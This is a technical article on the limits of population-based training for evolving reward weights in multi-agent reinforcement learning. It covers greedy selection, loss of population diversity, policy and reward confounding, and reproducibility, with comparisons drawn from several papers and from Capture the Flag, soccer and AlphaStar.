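Population-based training (PBT) is better at producing strong agents than at finding out which rewards are best. It selects reward tables based on how well agents play soon after receiving them, but those results also depend on luck and on the policies the agents inherited. Jaderberg and colleagues name three limitations of their Capture the Flag method: PBT is greedy, it is hard to keep a population diverse, and the credit assignment problem makes the reinforcement learning updates noisy.

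Most later tests of PBT tuned settings such as the learning rate, not the weights on game events, so they are indirect evidence about evolved rewards.

### Rewards that pay off late

PBT is greedy because it favours whatever improves results by the next comparison. In the invented example below, two agents start with the same policy and a rating of 1,000. Agent A has a higher reward for tagging, which soon improves its results. Agent B has a larger penalty for conceding, so it attacks less at first and needs time to learn to defend well.

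| Games since the change | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,050 | 960 |
| 2,000 | 1,080 | 1,010 |
| 3,000 | 1,090 | 1,100 |
| 4,000 | 1,090 | 1,200 |

After 1,000 games, a team of two Bs would have only a 26% chance of beating two As. If the outer loop compares them at that point, B copies A and loses its better table. After 4,000 games, A would have had a 22% chance against B and would have copied B instead.

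This happens in practice with the learning rate. Lowering it usually improves a network's performance at once, but lowering it too early leads to a worse final result. Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test. PBT cut the learning rate almost from the start, and networks trained with the schedules it found reached an average accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule.

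Greediness can also make PBT worse than not evolving at all. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, compared it with random search, in which 32 agents train separately with randomly chosen settings and never copy one another. Both methods tuned the learning rate and the bonus for varied actions on five simulated movement tasks. These are the scores of the best agent, averaged over the middle half of seven repeats:

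| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million steps | Random search, 1 billion steps | PBT, 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 |

Population-based training was ahead on three tasks after 50 million steps but on only one after a billion. On Walker2D it barely improved between those two points, while random search more than doubled its score. Doulazmi and colleagues describe how agents get stuck in habits such as running on one leg. Changing such a habit lowers the score at first, so selection removes agents that start to change it.

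They also argue that greedy selection tends to push down the learning rate and the bonus for varied actions. In DeepMind's first soccer experiments, the critic's learning rate and the bonus fell in every repeat, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that both settings mattered. But greedy selection would produce the same pattern even if lowering these settings hurt the agents in the long run.

### How long should the outer loop wait?

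Waiting longer before each comparison makes PBT less greedy, but it also leaves weak agents in place for longer and allows fewer changes. If the Capture the Flag system had waited 10,000 games instead of 1,000, each agent could have changed at most 45 times. At a 5% mutation rate, each reward weight would then have changed about twice on average.

The best interval depends on the task. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) tested intervals of 1%, 3.3%, 10% and 33.3% of a training run. PBT and its variants did best with the two longest intervals on Humanoid and the two shortest on Hopper.

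By comparison, DeepMind's minimum intervals were very short, at 0.2% of the run in Capture the Flag and 0.5% in the first soccer experiments. The actual intervals were usually longer, but both systems could replace a slow-starting reward table early.

Researchers have tried several ways to avoid choosing between short and long intervals:

| Method | How it works | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Faster Improvement Rate PBT (2021) | Some groups of agents select for how fast a network improves, not how good it is now | 76.5% on ImageNet, against 71.7% for PBT |
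| Multiple-Frequencies PBT (2025) | Four groups evolve at different intervals and exchange agents | Beat PBT and random search on all five movement tasks |
| Iterated PBT (2025) | Starts with a short interval and doubles it whenever progress stalls | Beat five earlier variants when their intervals were not tuned |

Faster Improvement Rate PBT assumes that if two networks perform equally well under similar settings, the one improving faster will end up better. To measure how fast a network is improving, separate "evaluators" copy it and train the copy further with settings from a greedier group. Dalibard and Jaderberg also tested the method on two simulated walking tasks, where it learned faster and scored higher than PBT and random search. They ran each method three times, with 50 workers per run.

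The method needs a large population. When Chebykin and colleagues limited every method to eight networks, Faster Improvement Rate PBT performed worst of the six PBT methods, probably because its groups were too small. The same could happen in DeepMind's humanoid soccer, which had only 16 agents.

Multiple-Frequencies PBT scored 9,545 on Walker2D after a billion steps, compared with 3,870 for ordinary PBT. Its slowest group evolved once every 50 million steps and its fastest once every million. An agent in a slow group can copy the network of a better-performing agent in a faster group, but not that agent's settings, which may be good only in the short term.

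A more sophisticated search for settings does not by itself solve the problem. Some variants use Bayesian optimization, which predicts promising settings from earlier results instead of mutating them at random. An earlier comparison of five variants, *To be greedy, or not to be* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025), found that the Bayesian ones tended to be greedier, and concluded that no variant was best both when short-term gains help later performance and when they harm it.

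### How a population loses its variety

Copying makes a population more alike even when it does not favour better agents. If 30 agents copied one another at random, they would all descend from a single ancestor after an average of (30 − 1)² = 841 copies, or 28 per agent. The Capture the Flag system allowed up to about 450 changes per agent, and selection usually makes a population descend from one ancestor sooner. Mutation keeps adding differences, but it changes each reward weight by only 20% at a time.

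Doulazmi and colleagues tested the effect of copying alone by giving every agent the same fixed settings. On some tasks, PBT still performed worse than 32 agents trained separately. A poor choice of settings couldn't have caused this gap, so the copying itself must have.

Loss of variety may be more harmful in team games, because the agents also train with and against one another. If they all attack in the same way, they get little practice against anything else. An agent whose reward table led to good defence against that attack would then rise in the ratings, even if it did badly against other styles of play. This weakness is hard to detect from matches within the population, which is one reason the soccer researchers also used fixed opponents from outside it.

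### Was it the policy or the rewards?

An agent that copies another takes its policy and reward weights together, so a bad reward table can spread because it belongs to a strong player. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, a theoretical paper on PBT, writes the copying step as

θ′ = θ\*, h′ = h\* + σξ.

Here θ stands for the network and h for its settings, which in Capture the Flag include the reward weights. The star marks the agent being copied, and σξ is a random mutation. In *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026), θ\* and h\* come from the same agent, which the outer loop chooses by the fitness of its network and settings together.

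In this invented example, the weaker player has the better rewards:

| Agent | Rating | Improvement per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 5 points |
| B | 1,100 | 20 points |

B would overtake A after about 7,000 games. But B's team has only a 24% chance of beating A's, so B copies A and loses the rewards that were helping it improve faster. A fair test would train the same policy with each reward table and compare the results.

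Copying nearly sets up this test, because the copy starts with the same policy as the original and a slightly different reward table. But the Capture the Flag system picked each agent's comparison partner at random, so the copy had only a 1 in 29 chance of being compared with the original next. Other settings may also have mutated along with the table.

Luck also makes the comparison harder. Suppose a new reward weight raises an agent's chance of winning from 50% to 52%. If an agent with the old weight and an agent with the new weight each play 1,000 games, the agent with the new weight will still win fewer games about 19% of the time, ignoring draws. That figure includes only luck in matches, but two agents with identical rewards can also learn different things from different experience.

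Copying can therefore improve results without finding better settings. In a HalfCheetah test with fixed settings, Doulazmi and colleagues found that PBT beat separate training simply by copying agents that had been lucky. PBT's results on HalfCheetah and Walker2D got worse when it also tuned the settings.

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, measured copying and mutation separately. They trained groups of eight language models to solve logic puzzles that a program could check. These are the average percentages of test puzzles solved near the end of training:

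| Starting settings | Eight separate models | Copying only | Copying and mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned by hand | 75.4 | 77.7 | 77.6 |
| Poor | 40.9 | 70.1 | 76.4 |

When the starting settings were poor, copying alone added 29.2 points and mutation added another 6.3. Mutation added nothing when the starting settings were good.

Capture the Flag agents seem to have started with equal reward weights, a crude guess, so mutation may have had more to fix there. Copying also cannot explain why the population with evolved rewards collected 23 flags in fetch and the one with Quake's points only 14, because both populations used it. But DeepMind's experiments had no control like Xu and colleagues' "copying only" condition.

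### Do the discovered settings work again?

If PBT finds good settings, they should also help a new network trained from scratch. Chebykin and colleagues replayed the best schedules from Iterated PBT on such networks. On three image recognition tasks, the new networks did as well as the originals, but on Humanoid, the average score fell from 9,272 to 6,939 and results varied much more between runs.

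Chebykin and colleagues ran the same test on a method that stops weak runs early instead of copying networks, and its score also fell by 25%, from 8,241 to 6,197. The drop in PBT's score therefore doesn't show that the original score came from copying. Both methods' scores are the best of many noisy runs, and a lucky winner will usually do worse when repeated. Chebykin and colleagues suggest that when training is unstable, as in reinforcement learning, it may be better to treat PBT as a way to train networks than as a way to find settings. They cite DeepMind's humanoid soccer paper as an example.

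Xu and colleagues ran a similar test with language models. They combined the final settings of a population into one fixed set and trained eight new models with it. These models did better than models with the original hand-tuned settings but worse than the population, so the final settings accounted for only part of the improvement.

A reward table might likewise help only the agents that evolved it, which would make it of little use to anyone training a new agent. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues reused the Capture the Flag training with new memory networks, but they evolved the rewards afresh, so they did not test this. Their experiment was also not an independent reproduction, because one co-author, Valentin Dalibard, had helped develop PBT at DeepMind.

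PBT remains in use in robotics. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes a simulator for training robots that includes PBT because some training runs progress quickly while others stall, especially when rewards are rare. This reason applies whether or not the settings PBT finds are good in themselves. In the reinforcement learning tests by Chebykin and colleagues, PBT could tune the discount factor and the overall scale of the reward. But changing the scale multiplies every reward by the same number, so it cannot make one event more important than another.

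### When individual success works against the group

Evolved rewards can also fail because selection favours the wrong thing. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) studied two games in which five agents collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when fewer remain nearby, so agents that pick everything quickly end up with less.

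Each agent's reward was the apples it collected, minus penalties, plus an evolved internal reward:

u = vᵀ max(0, Wᵀf + b).

The list f contains the recent rewards of all five players, so an agent could find it rewarding or unpleasant when others did well. Evolution set the 14 numbers in W, b and v, about as many as there were reward weights in Capture the Flag.

The results depended on how the researchers matched the agents and assigned their rewards:

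| Internal reward | Matching | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | No reward in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
| Each agent has its own | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| None | Cooperative agents play together | Same as with random matching |
| Each agent has its own | Cooperative agents play together | Very high |
| All five players share one | Random | About as high |

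With random matching and separate rewards, evolution tended to produce selfish agents. In an invented five-player version of Cleanup, an agent that cleans gives up 10 apples but lets every player, including itself, collect 4 more. The cleaner ends up with 6 fewer apples, even though the group gains 10. If fitness is an agent's own total, selection removes rewards that encourage cleaning. When cooperative agents play together, a cleaner also benefits from the others' cleaning, so cooperation can spread.

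Wang and colleagues (last row of the table) evolved policies and internal rewards in separate populations. For each match, they drew five policies and one internal reward that all five used. A policy's fitness was its own player's total, while an internal reward's fitness was the group's total. Because each internal reward was paired with many different policies, it could not spread just by belonging to one strong player. This addresses the joint copying problem described above, but the experiment does not show how much it helped, because they began sharing the reward and judging it by the group's total at the same time.

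Team games have less of this conflict, because team-mates win or lose together. If an agent guards its base and raises its team's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, its fitness benefits as much as its team-mate's. In Capture the Flag, the guard gets this benefit in every match, while any particular team-mate gets it only when the two are drawn together. Selection can therefore favour guarding even if the team-mate scores all the captures.

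The outer loop has to infer each player's contribution from a result the whole team shares. An agent that contributes little can win because of its team-mate, and only many matches with different partners will reveal this. DeepMind's humanoid soccer avoided the problem because both team-mates were copies of one agent, so neither could rely on a better partner.

### Calculating the change instead of guessing it

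PBT tests random changes to the reward weights. An alternative is to calculate which change should help. Zheng, Oh and Singh proposed such a method in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018). In their method, a neural network produces an internal reward that is added to the game's own.

Applied to the 13 weights in Capture the Flag, the idea works as follows. Let Nₖ be the expected discounted count of event k, and let ∇Nₖ be the change to the network that increases this count fastest. One learning step of size α changes the network from θ to

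θ′ = θ + α(w₁∇N₁ + w₂∇N₂ + … + w₁₃∇N₁₃).

If P is the chance of winning, a small increase in weight wₖ changes it at the rate

∂P/∂wₖ = α ∇Nₖ · ∇P(θ′).

The product on the right is positive if the changes that lead to more of event k also lead to more wins. So the weight on tagging should rise if learning to tag more helps the team win, and fall if it doesn't.

| | PBT in Capture the Flag | Gradient through one update |
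|---|---|---|
| Agents needed | 30 | 1, plus opponents |
| Training before it judges a change | At least 1,000 games, or about 1,400 updates | 1 update |
| Numbers it can adjust | About 20 | Thousands, such as the weights of a reward network |
| What it needs to know about winning | How often each agent wins | How each change to the policy affects the chance of winning |

The gradient method can tune many more numbers than PBT because it calculates a direction for all of them at once. PBT has to try combinations, and the humanoid soccer researchers suspected that even a few extra settings were too many for 16 agents. But a gradient through one update is even greedier than PBT, since it measures only a reward's immediate effect on learning. Measuring later effects requires calculating through more updates, which takes more memory and computing.

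The last row of the table describes a serious obstacle in Capture the Flag. Estimating ∇P requires working out how thousands of actions affected a single match result, and this problem stopped the wins-only agent from learning. PBT avoids it by counting wins.

### What AlphaStar kept

DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level in 2019, also trained many agents against one another. Xu and colleagues list it among PBT's successes, but the published system did not evolve reward weights as the Capture the Flag agents had. Its main agents learned from undiscounted wins and losses and from extra rewards for following strategies taken from human games. Its "league" was designed to keep opponents varied by including other agents that trained to find the main agents' weaknesses.

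AlphaStar could learn from match results partly because its agents first learned to imitate human players. They could already play a reasonable match when reinforcement learning began, whereas the Capture the Flag agents started with random actions and rarely scored.
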